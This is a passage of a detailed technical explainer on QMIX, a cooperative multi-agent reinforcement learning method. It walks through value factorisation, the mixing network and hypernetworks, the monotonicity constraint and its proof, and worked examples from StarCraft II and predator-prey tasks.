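# QMIX and the monotonicity constraint in cooperative multi-agent learning

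## Why does a team that shares one reward need a mixing network?

QMIX is a method for training a team of agents that share a single reward. It belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. The method dates from 2018, and Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) gave the full account of it in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The distinctive part of QMIX is a mixing network, or mixer, which is used only during training. The mixer combines one number from each agent into an estimate of how much reward the whole team can still expect.

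In one scenario from the video game StarCraft II, five marines must beat six enemy marines. A separate learner controls each of the five. It observes only the units within a fixed radius of its own marine, and it cannot send messages. At every time step it picks one of twelve actions: move in one of four directions, stop, attack one of the six enemies, or do nothing, which only a dead marine may do. All five learners then receive the same reward, which grows with the damage the team has just dealt, so a learner whose marine wandered off behind a hill gets as much as the one whose marine fired the killing shot.

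### The decision process

Researchers model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Rashid and colleagues write it as a tuple ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩:

- n is the number of agents, here five.
- S is the set of states. A state s is a full description of the battlefield, including what no single marine can observe.
- U is the set of actions open to one agent. Agent a picks an action u_a, and the picks of all n agents at one time step form the joint action u = (u_1, …, u_n).
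- P(s′ | s, u) is the probability that joint action u leads from state s to state s′.
- r(s, u) is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- Z is the set of possible observations, and the function O determines which of them each agent receives in a given state.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

A single observation rarely reveals the state, so each agent also relies on its history τ_a, the record of its own observations and actions so far. A policy maps histories to actions. The team needs n policies, one per agent, that together maximise the expected value of the return r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + ….

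Finding the best set of policies exactly is infeasible for all but very small problems. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for the number of candidates. With only two possible observations, two actions and four time steps, one agent has 15 possible observation histories and therefore 2¹⁵, or 32,768, deterministic policies. Two such agents have more than a billion possible pairs of policies. In the worst case the computation grows doubly exponentially, so researchers use methods that learn approximate solutions from experience.

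### Q-learning, and the size of a joint action

Most of the methods in this area build on Q-learning, an algorithm for a single agent. Its central quantity is the action value Q(s, u), the return the agent can expect if it takes action u in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that had the correct values would only need to look up the highest one. Q-learning starts from arbitrary values and corrects them step by step. When action u in state s has produced reward r and a new state s′, the algorithm computes a target

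y = r + γ max Q(s′, u′),

where the maximum runs over all actions u′ available in s′. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target:

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + α (y − Q(s, u)).

Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best value in the next state is 6. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 5.14. The target is "bootstrapped", meaning that it uses the agent's own estimate for the next state in place of rewards that have not yet arrived. This lets the agent update its estimates before the game ends, but a wrong maximum in one state also causes errors in the values of the states before it.

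The agent must also try actions that currently look poor. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

Large problems have too many states for a table, so deep Q-learning trains a neural network to output the values by minimising the squared difference between output and target. Two techniques keep training stable. The algorithm stores past experience in a replay buffer and draws random batches from it, instead of learning only from the latest step. It also computes the maximum in y with a target network, an older copy of the network that it refreshes at intervals, so the target does not shift with every update. When the agent cannot observe the state, a recurrent network, which has an internal memory, summarises the agent's history, and this summary replaces the state.

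The algorithm can treat a whole team as one agent whose action is the joint action, but it then has to find the joint action with the highest value, both when the team acts and every time it computes a target. Ten agents with ten actions each have 10¹⁰ joint actions. A table with one four-byte entry for each would fill 40 gigabytes for a single state, and training would never visit most of the entries. A neural network that takes the joint action as an input solves the storage problem because it can generalise from the joint actions seen in training, but the algorithm still has to find the largest of ten billion outputs. Even the five marines have 12⁵ = 248,832 joint actions per step, and Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019), in *Deep Coordination Graphs*, point out that eight agents with six actions each have more than a million. If each of the ten agents could instead search its own list of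 ten values, the whole search would cover a hundred entries.

### Two extremes

Separate lists would also solve the marines' other problem, that no marine knows what the others observe. The marines need n separate policies in battle, but they do not need to learn separately, because teams like this usually train in a simulator, which can expose the true state and every agent's history and actions. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use all of this information during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. Amato traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s and remarks that nobody has formally defined it. The idea leaves open what the algorithm should learn centrally and how to split the result into n parts.

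Independent Q-learning does not use the central information. Each agent runs Q-learning on its own history, its own actions and the team reward, treating its teammates as part of the environment. The value it learns for an action is an average over what its teammates did during training. That average keeps changing because the teammates are learning too, so the guarantee that Q-learning converges for a single agent no longer holds. A replay buffer can worsen the problem because it stores experience from when teammates behaved differently.

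A shared reward also exposes agents to what Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call "spurious" rewards. For example, a marine that stands still while an unseen comrade makes a kill receives evidence that standing still leads to reward. Even agents that learn their individual values perfectly can fail as a team. If two agents do well when both go left or both go right, each rates left and right equally, so they may choose different directions. Still, Rashid and colleagues call independent Q-learning a surprisingly strong baseline in practice, so these problems don't mean it must fail.

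The other extreme is a fully central value Q(s, u) over joint actions. It can represent any interaction between the agents, but it suffers from the exponential growth just described and does not by itself yield a policy that a marine could follow alone. Sunehag and colleagues found that even with only two agents, their central learner often settled on a policy in which one agent worked and the other idled. They explain this "lazy agent" with the example of a football team whose reward is the number of goals. Once one player has become the better scorer, a shot by the weaker player lowers the average result, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves.

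One can also use a central value function only to train separately represented policies. Rashid and colleagues object that COMA, the best-known method of this kind, needs fresh experience from the current policies at every update, and that its central value function becomes impractical to train with more than a handful of agents.

### Adding up the utilities

Sunehag and colleagues proposed a middle way, value-decomposition networks or VDN. Each agent has its own network, which outputs a number Q_a(τ_a, u_a) for each of its actions. The team value is their sum:

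Q_tot(τ, u) = Q_1(τ_1, u_1) + … + Q_n(τ_n, u_n).

Training applies the deep Q-learning loss to Q_tot, using the team reward. The error passes back through the sum into every agent's network, so the designers don't need to define a separate reward for each agent.

The individual numbers are best called agent utilities, because they rank an agent's actions but don't individually estimate a return. If the team value is the sum of these utilities, adding 5 to all of one marine's utilities and subtracting 5 from all of another's changes neither the team value nor how either marine behaves.

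When the team value is the sum of the agents' utilities, its maximum is easy to find. Switching one agent to its highest-utility action cannot lower the sum, because the other terms stay the same. Starting from any joint action and doing this for every agent therefore gives a joint action that no other can beat. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) gives this proof in three lines. The largest team value is thus the sum of the largest utilities, so if ten agents have ten actions each, every agent only has to compare its own ten utilities.

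Sunehag and colleagues compared VDN with independent and central learners on seven small grid-world tasks for two players, and the versions with a learned sum did clearly better than both. In one task, the players earned 3 points for fetching an object and 5 for delivering it. The utility of the player about to make a delivery rose just before the reward came, although nothing in the environment showed who had earned it. The lazy agent problem reappeared on the hardest map of that task, but went away when the two players shared one network's weights.

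Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, later gave a name to the property that makes VDN usable by separate agents: the individual-global-max condition, or IGM. Write argmax for the action at which a function is largest. Utilities Q_1, …, Q_n satisfy IGM for a team value Q_tot at the joint history τ = (τ_1, …, τ_n) if

argmax Q_tot(τ, u) = (argmax Q_1(τ_1, u_1), …, argmax Q_n(τ_n, u_n)),

with the maximum on the left taken over joint actions and each maximum on the right over one agent's own actions. In words, the agents' separately chosen best actions together form the best joint action. The condition concerns only the top choice. A set of utilities may misjudge every other joint action and still satisfy it. A sum is thus sufficient for IGM but more than IGM requires, and QMIX exploits the slack: it replaces the sum with a more flexible function that keeps one feature of it, namely that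 raising an agent's utility never lowers the team value.

### Reading a payoff matrix

What that flexibility buys is easiest to see in games that last a single step. A payoff matrix describes such a game for two agents. Agent 1 picks a row, agent 2 picks a column at the same moment, and both receive the number where the two meet. Rashid and colleagues use this one:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
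|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1 | 8 |

Agent 1 can prefer B without knowing what agent 2 will do, because B gives a higher reward than A in both the left column (1 against 0) and the right column (8 against 1). By symmetry, the same is true for agent 2.

Even so, no sum reproduces the matrix. When agent 1 switches from A to B, the payoff rises by 1 in the left column and by 7 in the right, but in a sum the switch must add the same amount in both. The closest fit in squared error gives −1.5 for both playing A, 2.5 for the two mixed cells and 6.5 for both playing B. The best joint action still has the highest value, but that value is 1.5 too low.

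In a one-step game that error would be harmless. Rashid and colleagues added a first step in which agent 1 chooses between this matrix and another that gives a reward of 7 in every cell. They trained VDN and QMIX for 5,000 episodes with purely random actions, so that neither could miss a cell for lack of exploration. VDN learned a value of 6.51 for the best cell. The bootstrapped target carried that underestimate back to the first step, so the team chose the matrix with the guaranteed 7. QMIX learned the correct value of 8.00, and the team received the reward of 8. Both methods let each agent choose its action alone and differed only in how they combined the utilities, which is the basic argument for a mixing network. In larger problems, VDN is also limited because its sum ignores the state, which is available during training.

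Now change the 0 in the top left corner to a 2. If agent 2 plays A, agent 1 does better with A (2 against 1), and if agent 2 plays B, agent 1 does better with B. An agent's ranking of its own actions now depends on what its teammate does at that moment, which makes the payoff non-monotonic. Son and colleagues use a harsher example with three actions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
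| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play A. But against a teammate who picks at random, A earns −5.3 on average, while B and C earn −4 each. An agent that learns from these averages will stop choosing A, a failure known as relative overgeneralisation. Utilities that satisfy IGM exist here, such as 1 for A and 0 for B and C, so the difficulty is learning them.

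### Two test beds

Much of the experimental work on QMIX uses the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, which is where the five marines example comes from. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced it as a set of battles without the full game's economy and base-building. Each learner controls one unit, with a sight range of nine and a shooting range of six, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. A learner can't tell a teammate who is out of sight from one who is dead. Depending on the scenario, a team has between 2 and 27 units, and each unit has 7 to 70 actions. The team is rewarded for damage dealt, plus 10 points per kill and 200 for victory. These rewards are then scaled, and *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) gives the scaled maximum as about 20. Running out of time counts as defeat. The usual score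 is the share of test battles won with exploration switched off. Some of the 14 scenarios have equal armies, and others give the enemy extra units. *SMACv2* (2022) describes a third kind that requires a particular trick, such as using six units to block a narrow corridor against twenty-four.

The predator-prey task is much simpler and was designed to provoke relative overgeneralisation. In the version by Böhmer and colleagues, eight hunters chase eight randomly moving prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and each hunter observes only the 5 × 5 square around it. A hunter can move in four directions, stay put or try to catch an adjacent prey. If two hunters next to a prey try at the same time, the team earns 10 and all three leave the grid, so the best possible total is 40. If a hunter tries alone, the team receives a penalty p. The episode ends after 200 steps or when no hunters remain. *Potentially Optimal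 Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relates the task to the stag hunt, a game in which players get the larger prize only if they hunt together. A larger penalty makes the task harder. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) uses p = 2, and *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies it from 0 to 5. If a hunter has a single partner next to the prey, and that partner picks among all six actions with equal probability, an attempted catch succeeds one time in six. The average immediate reward for the attempt is then about 1.7 with no penalty, exactly zero at p = 2, and −2.5 at p = 5.

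## How does the mixing network compute a team value?

QMIX trains three groups of networks together. Agent networks rate each agent's possible actions, the mixer combines the ratings of the chosen actions into one team value, and hypernetworks produce the mixer's weights from the state. The battle of five marines against six shows what each group does in a single training step.

### From observation to utility

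At time step t, a marine's observation o_t gives the distance, relative position, health and type of every unit in sight. It also includes the last actions of visible teammates and the terrain at eight points around the marine. The agent network of Rashid and colleagues turns this into utilities in three layers:

x_t = (o_t, u_{t−1}, ID)

h_t = GRU(FC₁(x_t), h_{t−1})

Q_a(τ_a, ·) = FC₂(h_t)

FC denotes a fully connected layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant, the bias, to each output. GRU denotes a gated recurrent unit, a type of recurrent layer. The GRU stores a summary of the history τ_a in a vector h_t of 64 numbers, which it updates at every step from the new input and the previous vector. The last layer outputs one utility per action, so each marine has twelve.

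The input includes the marine's own previous action, u_{t−1}, because exploration makes some actions random. Without u_{t−1}, the network would have no reliable record of what the marine did.

All five marines normally use the same weights, which speeds up learning because each marine's experience trains the network they all use. They can still behave differently because the input includes each marine's ID, a row of zeros with a single 1. The third marine's ID, for example, is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Two marines with identical histories can therefore have different utilities.

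Each marine gathers experience through its own epsilon-greedy exploration. Rashid and colleagues lower epsilon from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 time steps and then hold it there. At 0.05, because the five marines draw independently, at least one of them picks a random action in about 23% of time steps. The marines choose their actions without the mixer, even during training.

### Where the mixer gets its weights

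From each marine's twelve utilities, the mixer takes only the one for the action that the marine chose. Write q for the resulting row of n numbers, here five. The mixer is a small network with one hidden layer, a row of intermediate units between input and output:

hidden = ELU(q W₁ + b₁)

Q_tot = hidden · w₂ + b₂

Each hidden unit applies a nonlinear activation function, the exponential linear unit (ELU). ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces a negative number x with e^x − 1, which lies between −1 and 0. Without it, the two layers would reduce to one weighted sum of the utilities.

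In an ordinary network, training would adjust W₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂ directly and they would then be the same for every input. In QMIX, four hypernetworks compute them afresh from each state s. The standard sizes are these:

| Output | Hypernetwork | Numbers produced for n agents | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer weights W₁ | two layers, 64 hidden units | n × 32 | non-negative |
| Hidden biases b₁ | one linear layer | 32 | free |
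| Final weights w₂ | two layers, 64 hidden units | 32 | non-negative |
| Final bias b₂ | two layers | 1 | free |

The hypernetworks for W₁ and w₂ can output numbers of either sign, and QMIX takes the absolute value of each. This step alone enforces the monotonicity constraint. Each hidden unit adds up the utilities with non-negative weights, ELU never decreases, and the final layer adds up the hidden units with non-negative weights, so raising a utility can never lower the team value.

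Other functions would keep the weights non-negative too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions softplus, ln(1 + e^x), which avoids the kink that the absolute value has at zero. Softplus also treats negative numbers differently, turning a raw weight of −1 into 0.31 rather than 1.

The biases don't need this treatment, because adding a constant to a sum doesn't change whether the sum rises with a utility. The final bias depends on the state but not on any utility, so it shifts the values of all joint actions in a state by the same amount. In the open-source library DI-engine, *Source code for ding.model.template.qmix* labels this bias V(s), the usual symbol for the value of a state.

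The word "hypernetwork" comes from *HyperNetworks* by Ha, Dai and Le (2016), who credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with proposing in the early 1990s that one network could produce context-dependent weight changes for another. HyperNEAT later evolved a small network that generated the weights of a large one. Ha and colleagues instead trained both networks together by gradient descent, and QMIX does the same.

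Hypernetworks were introduced partly to save parameters. In a test on handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters generated the 12,544 weights of one layer of an image classifier. Accuracy was 99.24%, compared with 99.28% for the conventional network. QMIX doesn't save parameters this way, since its mixer for five marines needs only 160 + 32 + 32 + 1 = 225 numbers, while the last layer of the hypernetwork for W₁ alone has 10,400 parameters. Instead, QMIX benefits from a property that *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026) describes for hypernetworks in general, which is that a single set of parameters encodes a family of related models. In QMIX, the family consists of mixers, one for each state.

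### A forward pass by hand

A mixer with two agents and two hidden units is small enough to compute by hand. Suppose the agents' chosen actions have utilities 2 and −1, and the hypernetworks have produced these numbers for the current state:

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weight for agent 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Raw weight for agent 2 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Hidden bias | 0 | −2 |
| Final weight | 1 | 0.5 |

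The final bias is 0.2. Taking absolute values changes the weights to 0.5 and 1.0 for agent 1 and to 0.3 and 0.8 for agent 2. The hidden units then receive

unit 1: 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0.3 + 0 = 0.7

unit 2: 2 × 1.0 + (−1) × 0.8 − 2 = −0.8

ELU leaves the 0.7 alone and turns −0.8 into e^−0.8 − 1 ≈ −0.551. The team value is

Q_tot = 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × (−0.551) + 0.2 ≈ 0.625.

VDN would have added the utilities and returned 1.

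Now suppose agent 2 had taken another action, with utility 0 instead of −1. The hidden units would receive 1 and 0, and the team value would rise to 1.2. With the raw weights, the same switch would lower the team value from about 1.00 to 0.71, so the action with the higher utility for agent 2 would have the lower team value. Taking the absolute value of the weights prevents such conflicts.

### Why the hidden layer uses ELU

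The rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common activation in modern networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Rashid and colleagues advise against using it in the mixer because it combines badly with non-negative weights. A negative input to an ordinary network raises some hidden units and lowers others, because the weights have both signs, but in the mixer it can only lower them. If the utilities are negative, then unless the biases compensate, the hidden units are likely to be negative too, and ReLU sets them to zero.

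If agent 1's utility in the example changes from 2 to −2 and everything else stays the same, the inputs to the hidden units become −1.3 and −4.8. ReLU turns both into zero, so the team value is 0.2, the final bias, and small changes in either utility have no effect on it. Training relies on the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. Here the gradient is zero for both agent networks, so neither agent learns anything from this time step, however wrong the team value is. The hypernetworks for W₁, b₁ and w₂ are not updated either, so only the final bias can adjust.

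With ELU, the team value is about −1.02, and raising agent 1's utility by 0.1 raises the team value by about 0.014. This effect is small but has the correct sign, and it shrinks as the utilities fall further because ELU levels off at −1. In this state, the mixer can't output less than 0.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.3 for any pair of utilities.

The risk with ReLU depends on how many units output zero at once. A mixer with 32 hidden units and some positive biases may keep a few active, and the simplified mixer in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* does use ReLU. A bounded activation such as the sigmoid, which maps every number to between 0 and 1, would have other problems. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) note in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that these activations tend to make gradients vanish, and that a network built on them can represent only bounded functions.

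ELU restricts the mixer to convex functions. Sartor and colleagues explain that this is true of any network with non-negative weights and a convex activation, one whose slope never decreases. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2023) proves it for mixing networks and names ELU as one of the activations concerned. Rashid and colleagues, relying on an earlier theorem about monotonic networks, state that the mixer can approximate any monotonic function arbitrarily closely if its hidden layer is wide enough. But adding hidden units does not remove the restriction, because a sum of convex functions is still convex.

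The restriction matters even in a tiny game. Suppose an enemy has so little health left that one shot will kill it, and the kill is worth 1. Two marines each decide whether to shoot:

| | Agent 2 holds fire | Agent 2 shoots |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 holds fire** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 1 shoots** | 1 | 1 |

Shooting is never worse than holding fire, so the payoff is monotonic, but the standard mixer can't represent it because the second shot adds nothing once the first has killed the enemy. When agent 2's utility rises, each hidden unit moves to a part of the ELU curve that is at least as steep as before, so a rise in agent 1's utility adds at least as much to the team value as it did when agent 2's utility was low. The mixer's closest fit in squared error is 0.25 for no shots, 0.75 for one and 1.25 for two, which a plain sum could also produce. The mixer can represent actions that reinforce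 each other, as in the matrix with the payoff of 8, but not actions that make each other redundant.

Sartor and colleagues also show that three hidden layers are enough to fit any monotonic function at any finite set of points, provided the activations alternate between ones that level off on the left, like ReLU, and ones that level off on the right. The standard QMIX mixer has only one hidden layer and one type of activation.

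### Why the state enters through hypernetworks

A simpler design would feed the state into the mixer as extra inputs alongside the utilities. Because all the mixer's weights are non-negative, the team value could then never fall when a number in the state vector rose. But the state vector in SMAC includes the time each allied unit must wait before it can fire again, and a longer wait is bad for the team. Reversing the sign of that input would fix this. However, the vector also includes each unit's coordinates, and neither sign is right for those, because a step east may be an advance from one position and a retreat from another.

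For the agents to choose their actions separately, the team value must never fall as a utility rises, but it can change with the state in any way. Hypernetworks allow this because their own weights are unrestricted. The state can influence W₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂ freely, and the absolute value taken afterwards constrains only the path from the utilities to the team value. In the worked example, another state might give a final bias of −3 instead of 0.2. With the same utilities and everything else unchanged, the team value would drop from 0.625 to about −2.58.

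State-dependent biases alone would let the team value vary with the state. But the weights would then be the same at the start of a battle as at the end, which would limit how much the mixer could change each marine's influence on the team value. With state-dependent weights, a marine's utility can have a large effect on the team value in one state and almost none in another.

One might object to using the state because no marine has access to it in battle. In principle, a value function that depends on the state could favour a joint action that is best only for agents who can observe everything. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined this risk because QMIX's theory bases the team value on histories, while its code also uses the state. They proved that the state introduces no additional bias into QMIX.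 The utilities depend only on the agents' histories, and the mixer is monotonic in every state. For given utilities, then, the joint action made up of each agent's top choice has the highest team value in every state, though the state can change how high that value is.

The extra information may not improve results. Marchesini and colleagues found that replacing the state with constant or random vectors could work as well or better.

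### The target and the loss

Once the mixer has produced a team value, training proceeds much as in ordinary deep Q-learning. The loss for a batch of time steps is the sum of squared errors

L(θ) = Σ (y − Q_tot(τ, u, s; θ))²,

with the target

y = r + γ max Q_tot(τ′, u′, s′; θ⁻).

Here θ contains the parameters of the agent networks and the hypernetworks, and θ⁻ is an older copy of θ used for the target network. The maximum is over all joint actions u′ in the next state. θ excludes the mixer's own weights because the hypernetworks generate them.

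Suppose the joint action in the worked example earned a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the highest team value in the next state is 0.5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 1.495, which exceeds the estimate of 0.625 by 0.87. As in VDN, this error passes back into the agent networks. In QMIX, it goes through the mixer, whose weights affect how much of it each agent receives, and it also trains the hypernetworks.

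As in VDN, finding the maximum does not require a search through the marines' 248,832 joint actions. The mixer never decreases in any utility, so it reaches its highest value when each agent's utility is at its own maximum:

max Q_tot(τ′, u′, s′) = mixer(max Q₁(τ′₁, ·), …, max Q_n(τ′_n, ·); s′).

The algorithm searches five lists of twelve utilities, 60 numbers in all, and runs the mixer once on the largest utility from each list. With n agents and k actions each, the search covers n × k utilities instead of kⁿ joint actions. Adding an agent adds one list to the search and one row to W₁. The largest SMAC team has 27 marines facing 30 enemies, and each marine has 36 actions. That makes 972 utilities, compared with roughly 10⁴² joint actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) writes these separate maxima directly into the formula for the target, so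 the algorithm never searches over joint actions.

Two practical details change the target slightly. First, some actions are not always available. For example, a marine can't shoot an enemy who is out of range. DI-engine sets the utility of each unavailable action to −9,999,999 before it searches for the maximum. Second, Rashid and colleagues use Double Q-learning, in which the current agent networks choose the next actions and the target networks estimate their values. A maximum over imprecise estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance, and using separate networks to choose and evaluate actions reduces this bias. The search still scales linearly with the number of agents.

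### The training loop

The whole procedure fits into a few lines. A minus sign after a name marks the target copy:

```
repeat:
    play one episode; each agent follows its own
        utilities, with epsilon-greedy exploration
    store the episode in the replay buffer
    draw 32 episodes from the buffer
    for every time step in them:
        q      = utilities of the actions taken
        Q_tot  = mix(q, s)
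        best   = each agent's top available action in s'
        q_next = target utilities of those actions
        y      = r + gamma * mix-(q_next, s')
                 (only r if the episode has ended)
    take one gradient step on the sum of (y - Q_tot)^2
    every 200 episodes: copy all parameters to the target

mix(q, s):
    W1 = abs(hyper_W1(s));   b1 = hyper_b1(s)
    w2 = abs(hyper_w2(s));   b2 = hyper_b2(s)
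    return ELU(q W1 + b1) . w2 + b2
```

The replay buffer holds the latest 5,000 episodes. It stores complete episodes because the agent networks are recurrent, so to compute the right h_t for a time step in the middle of a battle, the algorithm has to run the current network through that battle from the start. CleanMARL's *Monotonic Value Function Factorization*, which documents another open-source version, describes a less demanding way to train the recurrent network. This method passes gradients back through short stretches of an episode, ten steps long by default, instead of the whole episode.

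Rashid and colleagues say that playing a full episode before each gradient step and exploring with epsilon-greedy are implementation choices. They regard three things as essential: each agent chooses actions from its own utilities, the mixer and hypernetworks compute both the team value and its target, and one loss based on the shared reward trains everything.

The settings can still determine whether a team learns. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) kept the default learning rate of 0.0005 but changed most of the other defaults for a task with rare rewards. It increased the batch size from 32 to 256, the buffer size from 5,000 to 200,000, and the training run from 2 million to 20 million steps. Reducing epsilon over 5 million steps instead of 50,000 proved critical, because with the faster schedule the robots stopped exploring before they had found the rewards.

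### What remains after training

After training, the designers can discard the mixer, the hypernetworks, the target copies and the replay buffer. Each marine keeps an agent network. At every time step, the marine feeds the network its observation, last action and ID, updates its memory vector, and takes the available action with the highest utility. If the marines shared weights in training, they all have the same network and differ only in their IDs and in what they have observed.

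The mixer and agents exchange little information, even during training. Rashid and colleagues compare the mixer to a manager that coordinates learning, with each agent sending it a few utilities and receiving gradients in return. If communication is limited, the agents could therefore train on separate machines without exchanging their observations or network weights.

The mixer also does not depend on what kind of agent produces the utilities. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies the same design to teams of language-model agents, using hypernetworks of 64 hidden units and absolute values on the weights. Each agent must still be able to find its own best action, which is easy when it chooses from a short list but not when the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. A variant named COMIX handles continuous actions by replacing the search through a list with an approximate search.

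## What do non-negative weights guarantee, and what do they rule out?

In battle, each marine takes the action with its own highest utility, without using the mixer. Taking the absolute values of the mixer's weights keeps them non-negative, which guarantees that these separate choices form a joint action with the highest team value the mixer can output in that state. This constraint also prevents the mixer from representing some payoffs, such as that of the two marines who could each kill the same enemy with one shot.

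### The proof

The first step shows that the team value never falls when a utility rises. Write z_j for the input to hidden unit j, W_aj for the weight from agent a to that unit, and w_j for the unit's final weight. By the chain rule,

∂Q_tot/∂Q_a = Σ_j w_j · ELU′(z_j) · W_aj.

The absolute values make the two weights non-negative. The slope ELU′ is 1 for a positive input and e^z for a negative input z, so it is always positive. The derivative is a sum of products of these numbers, so it cannot be negative. In the small mixer with utilities 2 and −1, it is about 0.72 for agent 1 and 0.48 for agent 2. A mixer with more layers has more factors in each product, but they are all non-negative too.

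The second step is the switching argument that also works for VDN's sum. Let û_a be agent a's highest-utility action and start from any joint action (u_1, …, u_n). Replace u_1 by û_1, then u_2 by û_2, and so on:

Q_tot(u_1, u_2, …, u_n) ≤ Q_tot(û_1, u_2, …, u_n) ≤ … ≤ Q_tot(û_1, û_2, …, û_n).

Each replacement raises one utility or leaves it unchanged, and the other utilities stay the same, so no replacement lowers the team value. Since the starting joint action was arbitrary, no joint action has a higher team value than the final one.

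In the small mixer, suppose agent 1 has two actions with utilities 2 and −2, and agent 2 has two with utilities 0 and −1. If both take their worse action, the team value is −1.02. Switching agent 1 to its better action raises the team value to 0.62, and then switching agent 2 raises it to 1.2. If agent 2 switches first, the team value rises to −0.92 and then to 1.2. The order changes how much each switch adds, but every switch raises the team value.

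Rashid and colleagues state the result for any differentiable mixer whose derivatives are non-negative. The proof doesn't depend on the reward or the amount of training, so the result holds for a mixer with random weights even before the first update. Amato remarks that IGM should ideally hold at every history, or at least at those the team reaches, and the absolute values in QMIX make it hold at every history.

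### Ties

The derivatives may be zero, so the proof shows only that no joint action has a higher team value than the separate choices. Others may have the same value. For example, if all of one marine's weights are zero in some state, switching between its twelve actions doesn't change the team value there, whatever its utilities are. Ties can also occur with a mixer that outputs the larger of two utilities, max(Q_1, Q_2), which is also monotonic. If shooting has utility 1 and holding fire has utility 0 for both marines, three of the four joint actions have a team value of 1, but the separate choices give only the one in which both marines shoot.

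Whether such a mixer satisfies IGM depends on the definition used. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* requires only that every combination of individually best actions maximise the team value. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, require the set of these combinations to equal the set of joint actions that maximise the team value, which max(Q_1, Q_2) violates.

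Equality holds if every derivative is strictly positive, because switching any agent from a lower-utility action to its best one then raises the team value. ELU always has a positive slope, so the standard mixer meets this condition in any state where each agent has at least one path of non-zero weights to the output. A trained hypernetwork is unlikely to output a weight of exactly zero. Rounding can still create ties, because in 32-bit arithmetic ELU is flat below about −17. With ReLU, as in the simplified mixer in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ties can extend over whole ranges of utilities.

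If several joint actions tie for the highest learned team value, the team can pick any of them without losing learned value, and the training target still uses the correct maximum.

Ties within an agent's own utilities are different, because the agents break them separately. If two actions of one agent have the same utility, the mixer receives the same input for both and must return the same team value. It therefore assigns the same value to every combination of tied actions, even though their true values may differ. In the earlier example of two agents who must go the same way but rate left and right equally, the mixer must give all four joint actions the same value, although two of them fail. Baisero and colleagues found that an earlier reformulation of IGM, introduced with the QPLEX mixer, mishandles ties because it allows the team value to be below the maximum even when every agent has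 taken one of its best actions.

### Sufficient but not necessary

A team value can satisfy IGM without being monotonic. Take the payoff matrix with 2 when both agents play A, 8 when both play B, and 1 otherwise. Give each agent a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B, and let the mixer be a function f with

f(0, 0) = 2, f(1, 0) = f(0, 1) = 1, f(1, 1) = 8.

Each agent chooses B, and both playing B is the best joint action, so IGM holds. But when agent 2's utility is 0, raising agent 1's utility from 0 to 1 lowers the team value from 2 to 1, which cannot happen with a monotonic mixer.

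The same construction works for any one-step game with a single best joint action, provided every agent can observe the state. Each agent gets a utility of 1 for its part in that joint action and 0 for everything else, so their separate choices form the best joint action whatever the other payoffs are. IGM concerns only the top choice. Monotonicity is stricter, because it requires each agent's full ranking of its actions to stay the same whatever its teammates choose, but it is easy to build into a network.

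### Best according to the mixer

The guarantee relates the utilities only to the learned team value, which may not reflect the rewards accurately. If training has produced a team value that is highest for a poor joint action, the agents will choose that action even though IGM holds.

Such an error can occur when an agent cannot tell two states apart. Its utilities depend only on its own history, so they must rank its actions in the same order in both states, and a monotonic mixer cannot reverse that order. For this reason, Rashid and colleagues accept that QMIX cannot always represent the true optimal values when agents observe only part of the state.

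Marchesini and colleagues tested their methods on a task where the problem is severe. Two agents earn 100 for pushing a large box to a goal together, while a small box that one agent can push alone earns 10. Each agent observes only the cell in front of it. An agent facing the large box therefore sees the same thing whether or not its partner is beside it, but pushing that box alone carries a penalty of 10. The agent can infer its partner's position only from earlier observations.

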